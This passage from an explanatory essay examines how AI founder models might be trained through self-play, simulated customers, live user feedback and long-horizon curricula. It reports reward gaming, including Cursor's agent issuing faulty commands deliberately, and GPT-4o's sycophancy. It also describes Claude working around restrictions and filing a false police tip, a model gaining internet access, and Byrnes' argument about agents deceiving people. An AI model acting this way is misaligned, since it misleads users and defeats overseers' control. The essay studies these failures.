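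The 67% result is surprising because the model improved almost as much even when neither role's reward used the interpreter's answers, provided the interpreter chose which programs to admit. Outside information can therefore enter through the choice of problems as well as the scoring. The result also shows that strengthening abilities a model already partly has can be very valuable. But the filter had to be strict. When it let in 40% of the faulty programs, accuracy fell to 0.4%. When it let in 5%, the agreement reward had already begun to diverge from correctness on the training problems, but test accuracy had barely changed, so a developer watching only the test score would have missed the divergence.

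Even with the strict filter, progress eventually stopped. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs entered the training pool. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that lasting improvement requires a system to keep seeking new information from outside. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) gives an example from AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. When the proposer explored the apps before writing tasks, the trained model completed 45.8% of the test tasks, compared with 29.5% when the proposer invented tasks without exploring them first.

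### Valid problems that nobody has

A checker can confirm that a problem has a right answer, but not that people will face that problem. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026), a model put bugs into working programs and then repaired them. Unit tests confirmed that each bug broke the program and that each repair fixed it. But programmers make only some of the many mistakes that can break a program.

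As training went on, the self-made bugs became harder and less realistic. The fixer got better at repairing human-written bugs at first, then got worse. The researchers corrected this with 900 reference bugs, some written by people and some taken from models' failed attempts at programming tasks. They trained the fixer directly on some of these bugs and gave the bug-writer a bonus for producing similar ones.

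| Training | All bugs repaired | Human-written bugs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | – |
| Self-play | 29.1% | 63.7% |
| Self-play with mixed reference bugs | 36.1% | 65.0% |
| Self-play with only human-written reference bugs | 34.4% | 67.5% |

As few as 50 reference bugs helped, but with the mixed set the final difference on human-written bugs was only about two programs out of 127. Most of the overall gain came from bugs that models had made by accident. The experiment is therefore better evidence that self-play drifts away from real problems in general than that it greatly harms performance on human-written bugs.

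Others have found similar drift and used similar anchors. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, the theorem-writer tended to produce artificially complicated theorems until another copy of the model scored them for relevance to target problems the solver had not yet solved. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards a proposer when training on its problem would change the solver's parameters in the same direction as training on a set of reference problems.

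Documents can ground self-made tasks outside programming and mathematics. In *SPICE*, the proposer reads a passage, writes a question and takes the answer from the text. The solver must answer without seeing the passage. Early in training, the proposer used a passage about the solar system to write a question about the Moon's diameter. Later, it used the same passage to write a puzzle about eclipses on another planet.

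Training without the documents raised the average score from 35.8% to 40.7%, and training with them raised it to 43.9%. The documents helped, but more than half of the gain came without them. A developer could give the proposer customer reviews or interviews with founders. The solver would then learn what those people said or wrote, which may differ from what other customers would do.

### Finding the writer with missing information

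*From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring open-ended work automatically by turning the task into a social deduction game with five players, all copies of one model. When the model practises summarising, four players receive a complete government report, and the fifth, the spy, receives the same report with 20% of the text hidden. All five write summaries, read one another's and vote for the one they think the spy wrote.

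The system knows who the spy is, so it can score the votes exactly. The writers' reward depends on the votes they receive. Let m_s be the number of votes for the spy, m_i the number for ordinary player i, and m̄ the average for the four ordinary players. With both of the method's adjustable weights set to 1, the rewards are

spy: −(m_s − m̄)

ordinary player i: (m_s − m̄)/4 − (m_i − m̄)

Suppose the spy gets three votes and one ordinary player gets two. The average m̄ is 0.5, so the spy's reward is −2.5. The ordinary player with two votes gets −0.875, and each of the other three gets +1.125. The player who got −0.875 had the whole report and may have written an excellent summary, but copies of the same model judged it suspicious.

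The writers therefore earn more reward the less their text looks, to these copies, as if its author was missing information. This is close to what makes a good summary, and the voters' training is grounded in a known fact about each game. The same reward also improved stories, though it is less obvious why. Ten doctoral students ranked stories for 400 prompts without knowing which model wrote them. They placed the trained model's story above the original model's 80% of the time on one set of prompts and 85% on the other.

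Training on the game worked about as well as training with a model judge. When GPT-4o compared stories, those from the game-trained model won 48.9% and 48.2% of the time against those from a model trained with GPT-4o as a rubric judge. The rubric grading had cost about $900. But training on the mathematical version of the game made the model worse at writing, so the form of the game is not enough to teach a general skill.

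A designer could adapt the game to business plans by hiding a market report from one of five planners. The reward would favour plans that seem well informed. If all five planners shared a mistaken belief about what customers want, none would look suspicious for repeating it.

### A thousand invented objections

Suppose a developer uses the proposer–solver loop to train a model to act as the founder of the coffee-machine repair company. One copy of the model plays café owners and invents a thousand objections, another answers them, and a third judges the answers. Price accounts for 40% of the invented objections and the manufacturer's warranty for 1%, but 30% of real owners would refuse because an outside repair might invalidate the warranty.

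Nothing in the loop compares the 1% with the 30%. The mix of objections will change during training, because the proposer gets less reward for complaints about price once the solver can answer them. But the changes depend on the solver's weaknesses and the judge's opinions, so they won't necessarily bring the mix closer to what café owners say. The founder may become very good at answering objections that customers rarely raise. Tests can confirm that a bug is fixed, but only a customer can show that an answer was persuasive.

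The best reply is that the model has already learned a great deal about people from the product reviews, complaints, sales manuals and arguments between business partners in its original training text. It may have learned that warranties matter to café owners but fail to use this knowledge when it plays a founder. Self-play could bring out that knowledge, much as the agreement reward brought out the ability to predict programs. This would be useful even if training added no new knowledge, because a founder who gets one chance to answer a customer gains little from an answer the model would produce only once in 32 attempts.

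However, programs are a favourable case because they have definite answers. The model's most common belief about customers, by contrast, may only reflect who writes online. Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the judge and existing human knowledge limit their method when there is no verifiable reward. They expect self-play to go further once AI systems can collect their own evidence.

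A developer could test the reply with products launched after the model's training text ended. Three versions of the model would forecast how often customers raise each objection:

- the original model, averaging many answers;
- the model after self-play without customer data;
- the model after self-play anchored to real objections to other products.

The developer would then compare the forecasts with recorded sales calls. If the second version beat the first, self-play would have brought out knowledge that repeated sampling alone did not. If only the third beat the first, the real objections were probably necessary. Unanchored self-play should also help more with products that people discuss widely online, such as phones, than with hospital purchasing software. Predicting an objection is easier than overcoming it, so the developer would also need to assign real customers to each version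 at random and count the sales.

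## Practising on simulated people and learning from real ones

Real sales calls would be both the best training and the best test for a founder model, but a café owner can hear a first pitch only once. Developers therefore often have a language model play the customer. A simulated owner answers immediately, costs little, and can hear 16 different pitches, each for the first time. But this practice helps the policy only to the extent that real owners would react the same way. The *simulation gap* is the difference between how a simulated environment or person behaves and how the real one does.

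### How errors in a simulator become lessons

The simulator starts with a description of the customer, including what they want, what they know and how patient they are. The policy sees only the conversation. The two take turns until the customer ends the conversation or it reaches a limit, and then a program or a model judge scores the result. The algorithm updates the policy but not the simulator.

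Training therefore maximises the policy's reward with simulated customers, J_sim, but the developer wants a high reward with real ones, J_real. If the two differ by at most ε for every policy, the policy that scores best in the simulator is at most 2ε worse with real customers than the best possible policy, because the simulator can overrate the first by at most ε and underrate the second by at most ε. But the developer can only check the simulator against past conversations with people, and training searches for new behaviour that scores well.

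Suppose the founder of the coffee-machine repair company can open a sales call in two ways.

| Opening | Simulated owners who sign | Real owners who sign |
|---|---|---|
| Asks how the café handles repairs now | 60% | 30% |
| Presses for a decision at once | 80% | 10% |

The simulated owners are too polite to refuse, so the simulator overrates the second opening by 70 percentage points. The policy learns to press them, and its results with real owners fall from 30% to 10% while its training reward rises. Overrating both openings by 30 points would have done no harm, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward.

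*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) describes a form of reward hacking in which a policy learns to win the simulator's approval instead of completing the task. This can happen because simulators tend to agree with a model even when the model is wrong.

### How simulated customers differ from real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between simulated and real users with τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. A customer asks an agent to change a flight or return a purchase, and the agent must follow company policy while using tools to update a database. Normally a language model plays the customer. The researchers recruited 451 people in the United States to play the same customers in 165 tasks, in three batches, and compared them with 31 simulators. GPT-5.2 was the agent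 in every case.

They combined six measures into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100:

USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100(1 − ECE) + Eval] / 6

D1 to D4 compare how simulated and real customers write, give out information, handle uncertainty, and react when things go wrong. ECE, the calibration error, is the average difference between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers, across tasks grouped by difficulty. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

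For each behaviour in D1 to D4, the score is twice the smaller rate divided by the sum of the two rates, times 100. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of about 48. Because the score compares averages, a simulator can score 100 without behaving like any real customer. This would happen if half of all customers were always polite, half never were, and the simulator was polite at random half the time.

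The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared the batches with one another. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Four models that other researchers had specially trained to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

Most simulators made the agent's job too easy. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Simulators would offer full details in polished sentences, where a person typed a name and postcode and waited. When the agent made a mistake, people were more likely to complain, while simulators politely suggested something else.

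Simulators also rated the agent too highly afterwards. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale's range and its overall performance by 18%, but was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

The benchmark's automatic reward, which checks the final state of the database, matched people's opinions poorly. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that earned a reward of 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that earned a reward of 1. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and other qualities were almost the same for both groups. Some of the disagreement could be the participants' mistakes, since a customer may not notice that an agent has changed the wrong order. But training on this reward would give a policy little incentive to improve the experience that customers described.

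Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5 mini a more difficult simulated user by telling it to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, its politeness moved closer to people's, but it became far too uncertain and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The experiment was small and tested only one prompt.

Training models specifically to simulate users has since worked better. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter simulator on human conversations, on users' own reports of what they had been thinking, and on 13 awkward habits, such as adding new demands or ignoring a question. The most common habit in their data was judging an answer by a standard the user had never mentioned. On a five-part version of the index, without the ratings, the simulator scored 80.2, against 76.7 for GPT-5.5 and 91.8 for people. A model judge could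 still tell the simulator's conversations from human ones about 89% of the time.

Phan and colleagues also report that agents succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when leading general-purpose models played the customer, compared with 63.6% when people did. The figure for people appears to come from the earlier study and an older agent, so the simulators may not account for the whole difference.

### Which customers the simulators resemble

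The people in the first study were mostly English-speaking Americans following a script. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant tried four of 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent. The American participants spoke either Standard American English or African American Vernacular English. Most groups had about 40 people.

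| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, standard English, aged 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American English, aged 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| US, standard English, aged 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, African American English, aged 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

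Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of standard English and 39.4% with speakers of African American English. The difference was still significant after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were not significant. The oldest group of African American English speakers had only 22 people, so its figures are less certain.

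The choice of simulator also affected the results. The same agent's success rate on all the retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

The simulator wasn't always too easy. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans, but it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with them on tasks where its simulated success rate had been 60%. Chance may explain part of the 30.8%, because the researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task would fail all five runs about a third of the time.

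Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people, who more often misunderstood or left something out. A founder model that practised on these simulators would learn to avoid its own mistakes but get less practice at recovering from a customer's. It might also serve some groups of customers worse than others, and the difference would not show up in its training reward.

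### Training on simulated users and testing on people

Both studies tested simulators as a way to evaluate agents, not to train them, so they don't show how much the gap harms training. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by training copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to act like a person. The other was the same model after further training on what people had typed in a large collection of real chatbot conversations.

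Then 283 people each worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two of the assistants at once. They chose the better reply at every turn, for at least five turns. Model judges gave the scores in the table, which are out of 100.

| Assistant | Score with the role-playing user | Score with the user trained on real chats | Preferred by people to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
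| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the user based on real chats | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Practising with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score by 20 points in simulation but made no detectable difference with real people. Practising with the more realistic user produced a modest but real improvement with people. A developer who tested both assistants only on the role-playing user would have considered them equally good.

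On a separate test based on real requests, the assistant trained with the basic role-player beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. More realistic instructions, which started each conversation with a real person's message and gave the role-player varied personalities, raised this to 61.3%. The simulated user trained on real chats raised it to 68.4%. Using a larger model as the role-player brought no significant gain, but a larger model trained on real chats raised the figure to 75.0%. The advantage of training with the more realistic user was largest in creative writing and disappeared in mathematics and programming, where the correctness of an answer doesn't depend on who asked.

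*DIAL* (2025) mentions earlier work in which policies trained on simulators built with neural networks also did better with real users. Simulated practice can therefore transfer to people, and a few thousand recorded sales calls might make a simulated café owner much more useful. But Suh and colleagues used a small assistant and short conversations, and measured which paragraph people preferred. Nobody had to pay for anything or decide whether to renew a contract. The researchers also warn that a simulator has to stay realistic as the policy changes. Recorded sales calls show how owners react to human sellers' pitches, but training may produce quite different pitches.

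Testing agents on many simulators is cheaper than testing them on people. Phan and colleagues trained some agents with their own simulator and others with GPT-5.5, then tested both on nine other simulators. Agents trained with their simulator did better on all nine, and the average score rose from 26.1 to 29.5. This makes it less likely that the agents had only learned one simulator's quirks. But all nine test simulators were language models, so they could share mistakes that comparing them would not reveal.

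### Why randomised simulators work for robots

Robotics offers the best argument for training in an inaccurate simulator. With *domain randomisation*, a developer varies the simulator's settings from one episode to the next, and the policy maximises

E_ξ[J(π, ξ)]

where ξ is one set of settings, such as the friction of a surface and the weight of an object. A policy that copes with thousands of slightly wrong worlds may treat the real one as just another variation. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained a network only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. It could then locate real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

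OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) describes a harder case, in which a robot hand turned a block to a series of target positions. The real hand typically reached 13 targets in a row before failing with randomised training, and zero without it. The policy had a memory, so it could use the first few movements to estimate how this particular hand and block behaved.

The same idea has some support in conversation. *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) found that different language models played the same customer very differently. When DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, two untrained policies almost never persuaded it to accept. Training still improved the policy's results with every simulator tested, including ones it had not practised on. Phan and colleagues cite *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) as evidence that practice with more varied, human-like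 personas makes agents more robust.

For a founder model, the developer would have to vary much more than personality.

| Who | What would have to vary | Possible evidence for the ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Budgets, unspoken requirements, who else must approve a purchase, what makes them leave | Sales calls, contracts and cancellations |
| Rivals | Costs, how quickly they copy a product, how long they will lose money to win customers | Past price wars and product launches |
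| Regulators | Which rules they apply, when they act, how large the fines are | Enforcement records |

The ranges can determine what the policy learns. Suppose the repair company considers raising its price by 20%, and costs don't matter. The increase raises revenue if fewer than one customer in six leaves. If the simulator picks the share of customers who leave from a range of 0% to 20%, with every value equally likely, the average is 10%, revenue rises by 8%, and the policy learns to raise the price. If the range is 0% to 60%, the average is 30%, revenue falls by 16%, and the policy learns to keep the current price. A roboticist can measure friction to choose a sensible range, but the founder's developer may have no such measurement for a product that has never been on sale.

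Robots are also easier to simulate because the laws of motion are known, so a developer mostly has to vary numbers in equations that are roughly right. Varying a simulated café owner's budget and patience won't add an objection about the manufacturer's warranty if the simulated owner never raises it. A rival who notices the founder's strategy will also look for a way to beat it, whereas friction doesn't change in response to a robot's strategy. Self-play could supply rivals that adapt, but they would be copies of the policy and adapt as it does.

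A policy with a memory can avoid some of this by running small tests. In the pricing example, it could raise the price for ten customers first and see how many leave. Randomised practice might teach it to test this way even if every simulated market were wrong in detail, much as the robot hand learned to probe an unfamiliar block. Testing would help most with decisions that produce quick results and are easy to reverse, and less with choosing a co-founder or deciding which market to enter.

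### The case for learning from experience

Another way to address the simulation gap is to train agents in the real world. The best-known argument for this is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who developed temporal-difference learning. They argue that imitating people cannot take AI far beyond what people already know, and that agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

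Their proposal has four parts. An agent should learn over months or years instead of in short, separate conversations. It should act in the world and observe what happens, as well as exchange text with people. It should get its rewards from measured consequences instead of a judge's opinion of its plans. It should learn to plan in whatever way works, without having to reason as people do. If a user asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. To handle vague goals, the essay proposes adjusting this combination based on the user's later comments. Other signals it suggests include profit and sales.

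For a founder model, this would deal with some of the problems with judges and simulators. Real customers have the right mix of objections by definition. Learning continuously could also make credit assignment easier, since a value function can learn from each week's events. But measured signals such as sales are surrogates, and a model can raise them in ways that harm the company. The essay also accepts that experience in the physical world takes time, and says this might limit how fast AI could improve itself. The seven-year delay would limit a founder model in the same way.

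Steven Byrnes, who had argued that the brain learns by its own kind of reinforcement, raised a safety objection in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). An agent that learns to maximise measured signals and user approval has a reason to deceive or pressure people whenever that raises its score. Adjusting the reward after complaints doesn't remove that reason, because a capable agent could also prevent the complaints. The objection concerns agents much more capable than those of 2025, and how they would behave is disputed, but milder versions of the problem have already appeared in products.

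Silver and Sutton have since joined separate companies. Silver's is Ineffable Intelligence in London, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026). Three of the six "cofounders" had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. Kahn reports that the company is committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning. It is working with NVIDIA on computing systems for that kind of training.

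In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, two of the company's investors, Huang and Lin, describe a planned system that learns everything from its own experience, without imitation or initial training on human text. They say it will learn "in a world built to teach it", which sounds more like a simulator than a market full of real customers. A founder model would be hard to build this way, because agents that learn to communicate from scratch are unlikely to end up speaking English.

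Sutton co-founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed. In an interview summarised in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always approximate and it has to keep learning while it works. Huang and Lin and Sutton seem to disagree about whether a simulated world can be good enough. Neither company's public statements include a test on a task like founding a business.

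### Products that learn from their users

Some developers already train on real people's reactions. Cursor, which makes a code editor, described one case in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025). Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores it within seconds. In the company's example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

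0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the policy learns to make a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher. Cursor needed only about two hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update, so the feedback always came from a nearly current policy.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its agent for longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) reports two ways in which the policy exploited the reward. Cursor had been discarding attempts that contained a faulty command, so the policy learned to issue faulty commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the reward. Training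 on real users had removed the mismatch between simulated and real people, but the policy could still earn reward without producing the intended outcome.

OpenAI had a more public failure with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It released an update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery, but it did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

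The update had done well on standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. People can sincerely approve of an answer that is bad for them. A founder model trained on its customers' immediate reactions could learn to promise whatever they wanted to hear, and customers who believed those promises might then decline to renew.

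### The limits of live practice

Cursor's approach depends on a very large number of quick decisions. Its Tab model handled more than 400 million requests a day. By the formula used earlier for comparing founders, detecting an improvement from 30% to 33% in the share of people who accept an offer takes about 3,750 offers for each version. Cursor receives 3,750 requests in about a second. A repair company that pitches to ten cafés a day would need two years to test both versions, and would probably run out of cafés before finishing.

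Live practice also affects people who never agreed to take part. In reinforcement learning, a policy has to try bad actions to learn that they are bad. Suppose a developer runs 512 companies at once, each taking 50 actions a day, and 1% of those actions are misleading offers that the policy is trying out. About 256 people a day would receive one. A customer who signs a bad contract or an employee who leaves a good job can't easily undo the decision, whereas a programmer can easily ignore a poor suggestion.

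Agents can affect outsiders even when nobody intends them to. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) describes one such action, a false report about unsolved murders submitted to a Philadelphia police site. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

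OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) states that frontier training now runs without live internet access, that the company's strongest models continually test the containment, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

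Anthropic and OpenAI set these rules for themselves. Anthropic's suspension applies to internal evaluations, and OpenAI's ban applies to frontier training. Under either rule, a company can still learn from people by collecting reactions to a released product and training on the records afterwards. But a founder model needs to send emails, sign contracts and move money while it learns. Under OpenAI's rule, a frontier model could not do this over a live connection during training.

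A developer could have people check each proposed action and carry out the ones they approve. If a check took five minutes, 512 companies with 50 actions a day each would need about 270 full-time reviewers. The reviewers could prevent many harmful actions, but each policy update would still have to wait for the customers to respond.

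## Training on short tasks and testing on long ones, including real businesses

The remaining option is to train a founder model on tasks with quick feedback and rely on transfer, meaning improvement on tasks it has not practised. Toner's question about spillover was mostly about transfer between subjects, such as from mathematics to business. A founder model also needs transfer from short tasks to long ones, and a model that has learned to plan a good day of sales calls may or may not be able to plan a good year.

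### When only the number of actions changes

Long tasks are usually also complicated, so when a policy fails at one, the cause could be either the length or the difficulty. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by using sets of tasks with identical decision rules and reasoning that differed only in how many actions an agent needed to finish. Increasing the number of actions was enough to make training severely unstable. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of finding successful sequences of actions and of assigning credit within them, which fits the exponential loss of signal on tasks where every step has to succeed.

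Reducing the horizon made training stable again and improved results on long tasks. Models trained this way also did better on versions of the task longer than those in training, which Kim and colleagues call *horizon generalization*.

A developer can shorten a founder model's horizon by giving it larger actions. If one command sends an offer to forty cafés, the model takes one action instead of forty. If each action covered a whole day's work, seven years would take about 1,800 actions instead of 90,000, though the delay before the outcome would still be seven years.

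Subgoals are another way to shorten the horizon. *HiMAC* (2026) divides an agent's policy into a planner and an executor. In simplified notation, the probability of a plan z and the actions that follow is

P(z, a₁, …, a_T | x) = π_plan(z | x) × π_act(a₁ | o₁, z₁) × … × π_act(a_T | o_T, z_T)

Here x is the instruction, o₁ is what the agent has observed by the first step, and z₁ is the subgoal it is working on at that step. The algorithm can then improve the plan and its execution separately. For the coffee-machine repair company, a subgoal might be to sign ten cafés by June. A program can check whether the model signed ten cafés by then, but not whether cafés were the right customers.

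Dividing a task into smaller subtasks helps only up to a point. *StructRL* (2026) tested this with robot tasks lasting 800 to 2,900 steps. Success rose with finer division up to an average of five subtasks per task, then fell. At an average of 52 subtasks, it was 10 to 17 percentage points below the best result. For this experiment the researchers dropped their usual requirement that each subtask be checkable, so some of the decline may come from subtasks that nobody could score properly.

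A subtask can also succeed in a way that makes the next one harder. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a robot that grasps a bottle well enough to fetch it but in a position that makes pouring awkward. Similarly, a founder can close a funding round on terms that put off the next investor. The paper's robot system completed 88 tasks at least once but only 11 of them in all ten attempts, a difference that matters a lot to a founder, who gets one attempt.

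### Chaining short problems into long ones

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) made long problems out of school arithmetic questions by using each answer as a number in the next question. In one example, the first answer is that a babysitter earns $10. A wallet costs ten times that amount, and the second answer is that the girl saving for it needs $5 more. The 5 becomes the number of pages in a letter that a man writes to two friends twice a week, and the model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year (1,040). The model is rewarded only for the final answer, so nobody has to grade the steps in between.

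Before this training, the 3-billion-parameter model answered 82.8% of single questions correctly. If its errors had been independent, it would have got about 69% (0.828²) of two-question chains right, but it did much worse.

| Questions in the chain | Expected from single-question accuracy | Before training | After training on growing chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.5% | 35.1% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 56.7% | 20.1% | 37.8% |
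| 4 | 47.0% | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 38.9% | 3.6% | 9.8% |

The researchers explain the shortfall with a second kind of reliability:

s_j = p × σ_j × s_{j−1}

Here s_j is the chance that everything is still correct after question j, p is the accuracy on single questions, and σ_j is the chance that the model carries the earlier results forward properly. For the second question, σ is about 0.51, so the model succeeded about half as often when it had to use one earlier answer. Some of this drop may be due to awkward numbers, since a substituted answer can make a question harder than the original. But if carrying results forward is a separate skill, practice on single questions won't teach it.

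The training results support that view. The researchers trained the model for 200 steps on single questions, then 200 on pairs, and so on up to chains of five. Training only on single questions improved performance on single questions but hardly helped with longer chains. Training only on chains of five didn't help with long chains either, because the model almost never succeeded. Training on a random mixture of lengths also failed, even with the same computing power.

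The growing chains worked because each stage prepared the model for the next. After the model trained on chains of up to four questions, its success rate on chains of five had risen from 3.6% to 9.2%, before it had practised any chains of that length. At those rates, the share of 16-attempt groups with no success to learn from would fall from about 56% to 21%. Motwani and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with chain length when a model trains directly on the longest chains, but not when it follows this kind of curriculum.

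Although the model had trained only on school questions, its accuracy on competition-level mathematics and similar tests rose by a factor of up to 2.06. It still outperformed models trained by other methods when each had 128 attempts per problem, so the training seems to have added abilities as well as making existing ones more reliable.

A person could finish a chain of five school questions in a few minutes. Each question has one right answer, a single number which the person needs for the next question. A founder's decision changes the customers, employees and debts the founder has to work with later, and even afterwards nobody knows what the right decision was.

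### Raising the time limit in stages

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used much longer tasks in *KLong*. Their agent reads a machine learning paper and writes code to reproduce its results, which can take more than 12 hours. Running thousands of attempts to the end would be impractical, so the researchers stopped each attempt at a time limit and raised the limit with each stage of training. A model judge then graded whatever the agent had produced against a rubric.

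Before any reinforcement learning, the agent learned to imitate thousands of records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing this kind of work. The records were too long for the model to read at once, so the researchers cut them into overlapping pieces and put the paper at the start of each piece. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, warns against confusing the length of a task with how much text a model can read at once, or with how well it remembers information between sessions. A founder model could have trouble with any of these. For example, it might plan well but forget in year five what it promised a customer in year one.

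| Stage of training | Score on reproducing papers |
|---|---|
| General training for agents | 38.6 |
| After imitating the long records | 55.9 |
| After reinforcement learning with rising time limits | 62.6 |

Reinforcement learning therefore accounted for 6.7 of the 24 points gained, and imitation for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 69.8, so the agent was catching up with a model that could already do the job, and no such model exists for founding companies. More encouragingly, the gains carried over to four other tests, including tests of bug fixing and machine learning engineering.

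Seven years is about 5,100 times as long as 12 hours. Stopping an attempt early also works only if someone can grade unfinished work. A half-finished reproduction of a paper contains code that a judge can check, but a company stopped after two hours has only a name and perhaps a website, which are very weak surrogates for its eventual success.

### What a time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements of how long a task AI can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time t. In simplified form, the curve is

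P = 1 / [1 + (t/H)^b]

where b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is 50%, and H is the agent's *50% time horizon*. If b were 1, an agent with a time horizon of 27 hours would complete tasks of 6.75 hours 80% of the time.

A time horizon measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled human. Despite the name, it does not measure how long an agent runs or how many actions separate a decision from its reward. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

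Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's figures for November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled humans who had tried them.

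It is tempting to extend this trend to companies. A founder who works 2,000 hours a year puts in 14,000 hours over seven years. From 27 hours that is nine doublings, which at the current rate would take until the middle of 2029. But the calculation treats seven years of founding a company as one very long programming task, and METR gives several reasons not to do that:

- The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects time horizons in other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude.
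- The tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check. Most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic checks.
- The human times come from people with little background knowledge of the task, such as a new employee would have. Someone who knew the project well would often be faster.
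- A model with a two-hour time horizon cannot do every two-hour task half the time. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.
- A task has to be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

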